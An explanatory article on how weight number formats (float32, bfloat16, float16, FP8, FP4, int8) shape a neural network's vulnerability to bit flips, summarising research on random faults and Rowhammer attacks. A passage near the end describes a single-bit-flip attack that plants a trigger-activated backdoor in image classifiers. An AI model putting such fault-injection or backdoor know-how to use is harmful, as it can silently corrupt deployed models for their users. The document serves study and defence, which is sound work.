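# How Number Formats Affect a Neural Network's Vulnerability to Bit Flips

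## How weights are stored and what a flipped bit is

A bit flip is an unwanted change in computer memory in which a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, without any program having written it. Neural networks are vulnerable to bit flips because everything they learned in training is stored in memory as numbers, often billions of them. How much harm one flip does depends a good deal on the number format, the rule a processor uses to turn a group of bits into a number. A single flip can multiply a number by about 10^38 in some formats, while other formats keep the number within a fixed and fairly narrow range whichever bit flips.

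The numbers in question are mostly weights. A network consists of layers, and each layer takes a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and computes many sums of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

often with a constant added. The w's are the weights. Training sets them, and ordinary use leaves them alone. Most layers then pass each sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero, and the results (the activations) become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each possible answer. For an image classifier an answer might be "cat" or "lorry"; for a language model it is one of the many thousands of word fragments, or tokens, that could come next. The highest logit marks the answer the network rates most likely.

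If a flip changes one weight by Δw, the sum it belongs to shifts by Δw × x. A small shift makes little difference to a sum of thousands of terms, but an enormous one outweighs the other terms. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), a study of bit flips in image classifiers, explains that a program usually loads the whole model into memory and keeps the weights constant while it answers requests. A damaged weight therefore distorts every later answer until someone reloads the file.

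### Floating-point numbers

Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. The bits fall into three fields (a sign, an exponent and a mantissa), which the processor reads as

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The 1 in front of the mantissa is not stored, because every ordinary number in this notation starts with a 1. The exponent field holds a non-negative integer, and subtracting a fixed bias from it gives the actual exponent, which can be negative. The field's leftmost bit, called the top exponent bit, is worth more than all the other exponent bits combined.

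Formats differ in how many bits they give to each field:

| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bias | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 57,344 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 448 |
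| FP4 E2M1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalogue of number formats, describes bfloat16 as the upper half of a float32 number. It keeps the whole float32 range but loses most of the digits. Float16 has a narrower range and finer steps. The smaller formats are named after their layout, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two 8-bit layouts and recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals used in training. FP8 weights in a deployed model are therefore normally E4M3.

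A few bit patterns fall outside the formula. When the exponent field is all zeros, the leading 1 becomes a 0, which lets the format represent zero and some very small numbers. When the field is all ones, float32, float16, bfloat16 and E5M2 read the pattern as infinity or as NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result and turns the result of almost any arithmetic that uses it into NaN. E4M3 has no infinities and only one NaN pattern for each sign. Micikevicius and colleagues used the freed patterns for ordinary numbers, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448. FP4 has no infinities or NaNs. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (Vinayakumar, 2026) lists the values of FP4's sixteen codes as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, with separate codes for +0 and −0.

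Take a weight of 0.02, in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5. In base-2 scientific notation 0.02 is 1.28 × 2^−6. Float32 adds the bias to the power, −6 + 127 = 121, and puts 121 in the exponent field. The mantissa field gets the 0.28, rounded to 23 binary places:

| Sign | Exponent | Mantissa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01111001 | 01000111101011100001010 |

The rounding barely changes the value. These 32 bits decode to about 0.0199999996, and the next float32 number up or down is about two billionths away.

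### Integer codes

Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits, and the most common textbook version replaces each weight with a small integer, its code. A whole group of weights, often a layer, shares two further numbers that turn codes back into real weights:

weight = scale × (code − zero point)

The scale is the distance between neighbouring representable weights. The zero point is the code that stands for a weight of exactly 0, and it is useful when the weights are not centred on 0. If they run from −0.1 to 0.41, a scale of 0.002 and a zero point of −78 spread the 256 available 8-bit codes over exactly that interval. Some works write the rule differently. For example, *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) uses scale × code plus an optional offset, which is equivalent when the offset equals −scale × zero point.

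The codes can be negative, and the usual way to write a signed integer in bits is two's complement, in which the top bit counts as a negative power of two. For an 8-bit code with bits b₇ to b₀:

code = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

In a B-bit two's-complement integer, the top bit counts as −2^(B−1) and the rest keep their usual positive values. With 8 bits, 00000101 is 4 + 1 = 5, and 11111011 is −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 = −5. The top bit gives the sign, but 5 and −5 differ in seven of their eight bits, whereas negating a floating-point number changes only its sign bit.

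Many quantizers fix the zero point at 0 and drop it. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, do this for int8, the 8-bit case. They divide the largest weight (ignoring its sign) by 127 to get the scale, divide every weight by the scale, round to the nearest integer, and clip anything outside −127 to 127. For the example layer the scale is 0.5 / 127 ≈ 0.003937. The weight 0.02 comes to 5.08 steps, which rounds to code 5:

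| Bit value | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reading it back gives 5 × 0.003937 ≈ 0.0197, so quantization has already moved the weight by about 1.6%. In exchange the format has a hard limit. Whatever eight bits the memory holds, the decoded weight lies between −0.504 and 0.5, provided the scale itself is intact. (The extra 0.004 on the negative side comes from code −128, which this quantizer never produces but which eight bits can still spell.)

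FP8 and FP4 weights also need scales, because their largest values are only 448 and 6, respectively, and the steps near zero are coarse. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an FP8 version of a language model with one scale per tensor (a single array of weights) and no zero point. The quantizer scales each weight and then rounds it to the nearest E4M3 number, so the stored bits represent a floating-point number with its own exponent and mantissa, not an integer code. In the 4-bit formats, each short run of weights has its own scale.

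### Formats of deployed models in 2026

Float32 was the normal format when Hong and colleagues did their experiments in 2019, but large language models have since moved away from it. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) lists 86 publicly downloadable model files from eleven model families, released between July 2024 and August 2026. Counting the formats in that list, and inferring the few unstated ones from name or file size, gives 50 files in bfloat16, 27 in FP8, nine wholly or partly in 4-bit floating point, and none in float32 or int8.

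That is a count of files, not users, and it often includes a developer's FP8 version alongside the bfloat16 original. It also leaves out closed models and the versions people run on laptops, where integers are still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, lists versions in bfloat16, FP8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4, as well as GGUF and MLX files for personal machines. GGUF and MLX files mostly hold integer codes with shared scales.

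The most obvious reason to use fewer bits is to make the model smaller. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes up 934 GiB in bfloat16, 469 GiB in FP8 and about 274 GiB in NVFP4. The NVFP4 version is more than a quarter of the bfloat16 size partly because it quantizes only the experts, which are blocks of weights that the model uses a few at a time. DeepSeek likewise keeps the expert weights of its V4 models in FP4 and most of the others in FP8. A "4-bit model" is therefore usually a mixture of formats, and the effect of a flipped bit depends on which part of the mixture it hits.

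Much of the research concerns float32 or int8. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still flipped bits in int8 codes, then converted the result to bfloat16 to run the model. These findings apply to an FP8 or FP4 model only as far as the bit layouts allow.

### Where flips come from

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) lists ionizing radiation, temperature changes and running chips at very low voltage to save energy as causes of accidental bit flips. Servers can mask many of these faults with error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, but small battery-powered devices often lack the energy and chip area for it. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, so an attacker can corrupt data without permission to write to it.

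For a number format, whether someone chose the flipped bit matters more than what caused the flip. Random flips, including those caused by an attacker who cannot aim them, are equally likely to hit any bit, so the relevant measure is the average damage over all the bits of a model. An attacker who can choose will look for the worst bit, so the relevant measure for chosen flips is the maximum damage. The average and the maximum can differ greatly in the same model. A float32 weight has 32 bits, only one of which is the top exponent bit, so a random flip hits a top exponent bit once in 32 tries on average, while an attacker who can aim hits it every time. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. That result is reassuring about radiation, but it has little bearing on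 an attacker who needs to change only one parameter and can choose which.

### Measuring the damage

Experiments with random flips usually set a bit error rate, the probability p that any given stored bit flips. A weight of B bits then has at least one flipped bit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, which is close to B × p when p is small, so weights in shorter formats are less likely to be hit. A model with 7 billion weights fills 224 billion bits in float32 and 56 billion in int8. At an error rate of one in a billion, the expected number of flips is 224 in float32 and 56 in int8, though the effect of each flip may also differ between formats. Experiments that fix the number of flips remove this advantage of shorter formats, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from experiments that fix the error rate.

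The calculation assumes that each bit flips independently of the others. Bacellar and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that real memory also has stuck cells, failures along a whole row and bursts of neighbouring errors, which can do more damage than expected from independent flips.

For the effect on a classifier, the common measure is the relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

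The drop in accuracy is measured relative to the accuracy before the flip, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25. Hong and colleagues count a flip as damaging when the drop exceeds 0.1, and call a parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits can cause such a drop. For a quantized model, the accuracy before the flip should be measured after quantization, as Wang and colleagues do. Otherwise the drop includes accuracy lost to rounding.

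The relative drop in accuracy rarely reaches 1, because even a ruined model gets some answers right. Chance accuracy is the score from always answering with the most common class, which is 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with a thousand. This can make total failure look partial. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, scored 47.1% on four-option exam questions before Wang and colleagues flipped any bits. If the damaged model gave the same letter every time, it would score about 25%, a relative drop of only 0.47, although it would have lost all its ability to answer the questions.

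Perplexity, the usual measure for language models on plain text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit, so a damaged model's perplexity can reach the thousands or higher. Before any flip, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 8.43, which is about the uncertainty of choosing evenly among eight or nine tokens.

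## Why one exponent bit can ruin a float32 model

In float32 the example weight of 0.02 has the exponent field 01111001, or 121. A flip in that field leaves the sign and the digits alone and changes only the power of two. If the flipped bit is worth 2^k and was 0, the exponent rises by 2^k and the weight grows by a factor of 2^(2^k). If the bit was 1, the weight shrinks by the same factor. Flipping each of the eight bits in turn gives:

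| Bit value | Stored bit | Exponent after the flip | Weight multiplied by | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 249 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
| 64 | 1 | 57 | 2^−64 | 1.1 × 10^−21 |
| 32 | 1 | 89 | 2^−32 | 4.7 × 10^−12 |
| 16 | 1 | 105 | 2^−16 | 0.0000003 |
| 8 | 1 | 113 | 2^−8 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 0 | 125 | 16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 123 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 1/2 | 0.01 |

Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into a number with 37 digits, which can ruin the model. Any of the other 31 possible flips leaves the weight between −0.02 and 0.32. Flipping either of the other two exponent bits that are 0 raises it to 0.32 or 0.08, and flipping any of the five that are 1 shrinks it. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02, and flipping a mantissa bit can raise the weight to at most about 0.028.

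Nearly every weight in a trained network follows this pattern, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues point out that for any size from about 0.00003 up to 2, the exponent bits worth 64, 32 and 16 are already 1, so only the top bit and the four lowest can be 0. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, add that setting one of the lower bits to 1 cannot raise the exponent above 01111111, which represents sizes from 1 up to 2. For ordinary weights, then, a flip either leaves the size below 2 or raises it above 10^34.

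### Weights of 1 and above

A weight of at least 1 but less than 2 has the exponent field 01111111. Flipping the top bit makes the field all ones, the pattern that float32 reserves for infinity and NaN. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in that range becomes NaN. In weights of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so the flip clears it and shrinks the weight to almost zero. A weight of exactly 0 has an exponent field of all zeros, so flipping the top bit changes the weight to 2.

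| Weight | Exponent field before | Exponent field after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | 10000000 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 01111110 | 11111110 | 2.55 × 10^38 |
| 1 | 01111111 | 11111111 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 01111111 | 11111111 | NaN |
| 2 | 10000000 | 00000000 | 0 |
| 3 | 10000000 | 00000000 | 5.9 × 10^−39 |

Published examples of these cases are sometimes wrong. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026), which describes an attack on language models, reports that flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 produces about 3.1 × 10^38, but in float32 the result is NaN. Bacellar and colleagues illustrate the same flip with a jump from 10^−3 to 10^4, but the float32 result would be about 3.4 × 10^35.

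A weight that becomes infinity or NaN corrupts the sum on every input, whereas a huge finite weight has no effect when its input is 0. This is because infinity × 0 and NaN × 0 are both NaN. Few weights can become infinity or NaN from one bit flip, since most are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

### From one weight to every answer

If the damaged weight, now 6.8 × 10^36, receives an input of 0.5, it adds 3.4 × 10^36 to the neuron's sum. Float32 numbers of that size are about 3 × 10^29 apart, so adding a few ordinary terms doesn't change the result. ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, passes a positive sum of any size through unchanged.

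That number becomes one channel of the next layer's input. Each sum in the next layer multiplies the channel by its own weight (v₁ in the first sum, v₂ in the second and so on), and everything else in those sums is negligible. Before its ReLU, the next layer therefore computes

3.4 × 10^36 × (v₁, v₂, v₃, …)

The v's are constants, so the input image affects only the number multiplying them. Later layers of sums and ReLUs preserve this pattern, because if all the inputs to such a layer grow by some factor, all its outputs grow by the same factor, as long as the biases are too small to matter. The logits are therefore a fixed list multiplied by a common factor, and the same class scores highest for every input.

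This argument is exact only for plain layers of this kind. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so its damaged channel is a grid of enormous numbers. The layout of those numbers still depends on the image, so the network's answers can still vary somewhat. An input that gives the damaged weight a 0 at every position is unaffected.

The calculation may overflow first. The largest float32 value is only 50 times 6.8 × 10^36, so sums in later layers can easily exceed it and become infinite. A sum that contains both +∞ and −∞ is NaN, and so is nearly everything computed from it. If all the logits are NaN, software that looks for the highest one typically returns the same position each time, so the model again gives the same answer for every input.

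Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, but these layers don't contain the damage. Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, divides each channel of a deployed model by a fixed number recorded during training, so a value that is 10^36 times too large stays about 10^36 times too large. Language models mostly use layer normalization or a simpler variant, RMS normalization, which divides a list of n activations by the list's current root mean square. If one entry A is enormous, the root mean square is about A/√n. In a list of 4,096 activations, the enormous entry therefore becomes about 64, and the others, which carried the information about the input, become practically zero.

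Computing the root mean square requires A², which overflows in float32 once A exceeds about 1.8 × 10^19. The divisor is then infinite, so every value in the list becomes zero. Whether or not A² overflows, the next layer receives nearly the same list for every input, except that the sign may change.

Accuracy figures fit this account. In one of Hong and colleagues' simulated attacks, flipping a single bit in VGG16, a classifier with a thousand classes, caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.9992. This left accuracy below 0.1%, which is roughly chance. A model that always gave one answer would score about that, but so would a model that guessed at random.

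### How many weights are vulnerable

Hong and colleagues made what they describe as the first comprehensive study of single bit flips in neural networks. They tested 19 image classifiers: eight for MNIST (handwritten digits), six for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and five for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The MNIST models had between about 22,000 and 86,000 parameters. The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in these models, one at a time, and measured accuracy on all the test images after each flip.

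The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for the 138-million-parameter ImageNet version of VGG16, so the researchers took shortcuts with the larger models. On CIFAR-10, they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. On ImageNet, they also used a tenth of the images, and flipped only the top exponent bit in five random samples of 20,000 parameters. These shortcuts can miss harmful bits, so the figures for the larger models are conservative.

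| Dataset | Models | Parameters that one flip can make cause a relative drop above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 with ReLU | 45–51% |
| MNIST | 1 with PReLU | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 41–49% |

The damage often far exceeded the threshold. In LeNet-5, one of the MNIST models, about 40% of the parameters could cause a relative drop above 0.5. In three of the ImageNet models, nearly as many parameters could cause a drop above 0.8 as above 0.1.

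When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of the layers in an MNIST model, the share of vulnerable parameters barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.0%, so the number of vulnerable parameters roughly quadrupled along with the total. Among the ImageNet models, InceptionV3 had the lowest share, 41%, because it includes extra classifiers that aren't used to produce its answers. Without their parameters, the share rises to 46.5%.

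Smaller weights did not help much either. Hong and colleagues expected some protection from dropout and batch normalization, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small. Dropout lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. In the three models that combined it with batch normalization, the share fell slightly in one and rose in two. Shrinking a weight helps little because its top exponent bit is still 0, and flipping that bit still multiplies the weight by 2^128. A weight of 0.02 becomes 6.8 × 10^36, and a weight of 0.002 becomes 6.8 × 10^35.

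#### Position and direction

Almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit. In LeNet-5, Hong and colleagues counted 28,902 harmful flips in 28,879 vulnerable parameters. The harmful bits were overwhelmingly top exponent bits (the "31st bit" in their numbering, counting from the right).

Every harmful flip that Hong and colleagues found changed a 0 to a 1. The CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, had 1,185,964 harmful flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 moves a weight towards zero, so a weight between −1 and 1 changes by less than 1. Flipping the sign bit changes such a weight by at most 2, which the researchers also considered too little to cause severe damage.

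#### Why negative weights are often safe

About half of the parameters are vulnerable because about half the weights are negative, and ReLU usually cancels the effect of a bit flip in a negative weight. The inputs to a middle layer have already passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative. A weight of −10^36 therefore either adds zero to the sum or makes it hugely negative, in which case the next ReLU replaces it with 0. The network loses one channel, but it usually still works without it.

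In LeNet-5 the protection failed in the first and last layers. No ReLU follows the last layer, so a weight of −10^36 there can give one class a very negative logit and rule it out. With ten classes this lowers accuracy by about a tenth, which is right at the threshold for damage, while with a thousand classes it would lower accuracy by about 0.1%. For the first layer, Hong and colleagues suspect that the effect resembles corrupting the image. Another possible reason is that programs often centre pixel values on zero, so a negative weight can multiply a negative pixel and give a positive result.

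PReLU, a variant of ReLU, multiplies negative sums by a small learned number instead of replacing them with 0, so a sum of −10^36 remains enormous. When Hong and colleagues trained the same small MNIST model with PReLU in place of ReLU, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. The figure of one half is therefore specific to ReLU networks, which matters for language models because many of their layers have no ReLU or similar function directly after them.

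### The odds for random flips

For VGG16 on ImageNet, 42.1% of the weights were vulnerable. An attacker who knows the weights can pick a vulnerable one and succeed every time. One who knows nothing about the model but can flip the top exponent bit of a random weight would succeed 42.1% of the time. For an attacker who cannot control which bit flips, Hong and colleagues divide 42.1% by the 32 bits in a weight and get a 1.32% chance of success per flip. They treat this as a lower bound because it assumes that only top exponent bits do harm.

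Although each random flip has only a 1 in 76 chance of being harmful, 53 independent flips give an even chance of at least one harmful flip. At the same rate, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of at most 5% in the earlier experiment with that many random errors. That experiment presumably involved a different number format or milder errors, so its result should not be applied to plain float32 weights.

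Hong and colleagues also simulated unaimed Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, using records of where flips occur in 12 real memory chips. They ran 25 trials per chip, of up to 300 attempts each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 trials caused a relative accuracy drop above 0.1, but the number varied widely by chip, from 24 on the most vulnerable to one on the least. The average is 62% of trials, each of which could include many flips, although Hong's popular summary of the work, *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes it as 62% of bit-flip attempts.

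### The expected error

Bacellar and colleagues approach random flips mathematically. They calculate the average squared error in one sum, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, at a bit error rate of p. Let wᵢ′ be the weight after any flips, Γᵢ the average value of wᵢ′, and Ωᵢ the average value of its square. Their Theorem 2 gives

E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ xᵢ²(Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²) + (Σ xᵢ(Γᵢ − wᵢ))²

where y′ is the damaged sum and E means the average over all possible patterns of flips. The part before the plus sign is the variance, which measures how widely the damaged sum scatters around its own average. The part after it is the squared bias, which measures how far that average has moved from the correct sum.

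Floating point enters through Γ and Ω. The three fields flip independently, so Ω is the product of a factor for the sign, one for the mantissa and one for the exponent. The sign's factor is 1 and the mantissa's is less than 4. The exponent's factor is

2^(2(e − bias)) × the product, over all exponent bits j, of [(1 − p) + p × 2^(±2 × 2^j)]

Here e is the stored exponent before any flips, and j is the bit's position, counting from 0 at the right. The ± is plus if bit j is 0 and minus if it is 1.

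For the weight 0.02, the bracket for the top exponent bit (j = 7) is (1 − p) + p × 2^256, where 2^256 is about 1.2 × 10^77. Even at an error rate p of one in a billion, this bracket is about 10^68, while the other seven are almost exactly 1. The root mean square of the damaged weight is then about 2 × 10^32, although this bit flips in only one such weight in a billion.

The worst-case damage grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits, E. The top exponent bit is worth 2^(E−1), so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^(2^(E−1)) and the squared weight by 2^(2^E). Each extra exponent bit squares the largest factor by which a weight can grow, which is 65,536 with five exponent bits and 3.4 × 10^38 with eight. Bacellar and colleagues present this as an upper bound, since a weight whose top exponent bit is already 1 can only shrink when that bit flips. They also leave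 infinity and NaN out of the averages, so the theorem does not cover weights that turn into either.

Mean squared error is a poor guide to accuracy, though. A weight of 10^36 may damage a model's answers no more than a weight of 10^10, yet it adds 10^52 times as much to the squared error. Accuracy depends mostly on whether any top exponent bit has flipped.

The experiments in the same work support this. The float32 networks collapsed at bit error rates of around 10^−5. The standard test network had one hidden layer of 256 units, which means about 200,000 weights for MNIST's 28 × 28 images. At an error rate of 10^−5, about two of their top exponent bits flip on average.

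The same count could explain another of Bacellar and colleagues' findings more simply than they do. At that error rate, an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units kept most of its accuracy. They attribute the difference to the bias term, which can grow with the square of the number of inputs. But the wider network also has sixteen times as many weights, so it should have about eight top exponent bits flipped on average, compared with half a flip in the narrower one. Hong and colleagues found that the vulnerable share of parameters stays constant as width increases, which supports the simpler explanation.

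### Later float32 results

More recent experiments mostly confirm the importance of the top exponent bit. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) repeats the search for harmful bits among the sign and exponent bits of several image classifiers. The top exponent bit accounted for about 93% of the harmful flips in one small model and 91% in another. Most of the other harmful flips were in the exponent bits worth 4 and 8, which multiply a weight by 16 and 256 respectively when they change from 0 to 1. A small network can evidently lose a tenth of its accuracy even when the changed weight stays below 2. This happened less often in Hong and colleagues' models.

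Physical faults produce the extreme values that the arithmetic predicts. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that the weights in one float32 block ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before a single electromagnetic pulse and reached about ±3.4 × 10^38 after it. Between 1.17% and 1.30% of the weights in each block became NaN. A single flip can turn a weight into NaN only if its magnitude is between 1 and 2, and few weights are that large, so the pulses probably changed several bits of a weight at once.

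The direction of the flip also matters, as Hong and colleagues described. *RangeGuard* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in bfloat16, whose exponent field is identical to float32's. The conclusion about sign bits has held up less well. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) finds that carefully chosen sign flips usually did more damage to image models than exponent flips, although exponent flips could be worse in language models.

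#### Smaller exponent bits

The biggest change to the 2019 picture comes from attacks that avoid the top exponent bit. Li and colleagues wanted to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then give an answer the attacker chose. They explain that flipping the top exponent bit breaks the whole model, while flipping a mantissa bit changes too little, so they needed a flip with an effect between the two.

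To find out how large a change a model tolerates, they overwrote the last-layer weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier, one at a time, with values from 1 to 40. Many weights could take values between 1 and 30 with hardly any loss of accuracy, but far fewer could take 40. A single flip can move a weight to between 1 and 2, the low end of the tolerated range, if the weight is positive and its exponent field has a 0 in the top bit and exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 changes the field to 01111111. For example, 0.75 becomes 1.5, and 0.1 becomes 1.6. The example weight of 0.02 would not qualify, because its exponent field has two lower zeros.

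A last-layer weight of 1.5 whose input is normally around 0.1 adds only 0.15 to the logit of one class. The attacker designs a faint image pattern, called a trigger, that raises the input to about 10. The same weight then adds 15, which is usually enough to make that class win. Li and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with a different classifier for each. One flip lowered accuracy on normal images by at most 0.16 percentage points, and the trigger produced the chosen answer more than 99% of the time. An older backdoor method, designed for 8-bit models and adapted to float32, needed more than 2,000 flips for a slightly lower success rate. The new attack requires access to the weights and some sample images, so these results don't apply to random flips.

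Hong and colleagues' criterion would count the flip in this attack as harmless. Their 40–50% figure therefore includes only weights where a flip can ruin the whole model. Hong and colleagues also looked for flips that made a model misclassify one particular image while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. Fewer parameters allowed this, but the CIFAR-10 AlexNet still had thousands for some pairs of classes.

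Moderate changes are also harder to notice. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) describes an attack on float32 models that keeps the altered weights within the original distribution of values. A simple range check would catch a weight of 10^36 but miss these altered weights.

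## Float16, bfloat16 and FP8 weights

Converting a model from float32 to bfloat16 halves its size but doesn't make the worst bit flip less severe, because the worst case depends on the width of the exponent field rather than the total width of the number. Bfloat16 keeps all eight of float32's exponent bits, so flipping the top one still multiplies a small weight by 2^128. Float16 also uses 16 bits, but only five of them form the exponent, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^16.

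The table applies this to the example weight of 0.02, stored in each format without a scale. The figures are calculated from the format definitions, not measured.

| Format | Exponent bits | Share of all bits | Top-exponent flip multiplies by | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 25% | 2^128 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 50% | 2^128 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
| float16 | 5 | 31% | 2^16 = 65,536 | 1,311 |
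| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 63% | 2^16 = 65,536 | 1,280 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 50% | 2^8 = 256 | 5 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 2 | 50% | 2^2 = 4 | 2 |

E5M2 gives 1,280 instead of 1,311 because, with only two mantissa bits, it stores 0.02 as 0.0195. FP4 rounds 0.02 to 0, so flipping the top exponent bit gives 2, as it does for a zero in all of these formats.

Flipping one of the lower exponent bits has much the same effect in all five formats. Each format's bias, in binary, is a 0 followed by ones (01111111, 01111 or 0111), so the exponent fields of a given weight end in the same bits. For 0.02 the field is 01111001 in float32 and bfloat16, 01001 in float16 and E5M2, and 0001 in E4M3. Flipping the bit worth 4 multiplies this weight by 16 in every format. Hassan and Rehman (2026), in *UniCASE*, found that in trained image classifiers the four lowest exponent bits of a weight nearly always agree between float32, float16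 and bfloat16. They use this regularity to make room for built-in error correction. Bfloat16 has three more exponent bits between those four and the top one. In ordinary weights all three are 1, and flipping any of them shrinks the weight almost to zero.

### Numbers of 2 and above

Weights of 2 or more already have a top exponent bit of 1, so the largest increases come from flipping the next bits down from 0 to 1. A bfloat16 weight of 3 has the exponent field 10000000. Flipping the exponent bit worth 64 changes the weight to 5.5 × 10^19, the bit worth 32 changes it to 1.3 × 10^10, and the bit worth 16 changes it to 196,608. In float16, the exponent field is 10000, and the worst flip changes 3 to 768.

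Weights outside the range from −2 to 2 are rare. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) found only two in four standard image classifiers. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes training a small bfloat16 language model while flipping bits in a register that feeds matrix multiplication. Flips in the sign and mantissa had no noticeable effect. Flips in the exponent bits worth 8 and 16 made the trained model worse, and flips in any of the top three exponent bits produced NaN. Flipping the bit worth 64 or 32 only shrinks ordinary numbers below 2, so larger numbers were presumably passing through the register. These may have been activations, which often exceed 2.

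### How often a random flip hits the top exponent bit

Every floating-point weight has one top exponent bit, however short the format. At a fixed bit error rate, the expected number of flipped top exponent bits therefore depends only on the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and an error rate of one in a billion, the expected number is seven in float32, float16, bfloat16 and FP8. Converting to a shorter format removes mantissa bits, whose flips rarely matter, but keeps the dangerous top exponent bit.

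For a fixed number of flips, shorter formats are more vulnerable because the top exponent bit is one bit in 32 in float32, one in 16 in the 16-bit formats and one in eight in FP8. Hong and colleagues estimated that a random flip has a 1.32% chance of harming VGG16 in float32. In bfloat16, nearly the same weights should be vulnerable because the exponents hardly change, but each weight has half as many bits, so the chance would be about 2.6%. The bfloat16 figure comes only from this arithmetic, and nobody appears to have repeated the full search in that format.

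Flips that landed in the removed mantissa bits would have done little damage. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) flipped random bits in one field of the stored floating-point weights at a time and found that the mantissa was resilient enough to offset part of the damage from exponent flips when flips could land anywhere. The share of exponent bits therefore matters in experiments that inject one flip per trial, as most comparisons between formats do.

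### Float16 in practice

The largest value a bit flip can produce in a float16 weight is smaller than in bfloat16 by a factor of about 5 × 10^33, but a flip in float16 can still ruin an image classifier. *GPUHammer* (2025) used Rowhammer on a graphics card to flip bits in classifiers with float16 weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut ImageNet accuracy from 80% to 0.02%, while flips in mantissa bits had a negligible effect. The 0.02% is the worst result from up to 50 attempts on different weights, so it shows the damage an attacker can do by selecting the flip. None of the available flips landed on the top exponent bit of a float32 weight, so the experiment cannot show whether float16 is safer than float32.

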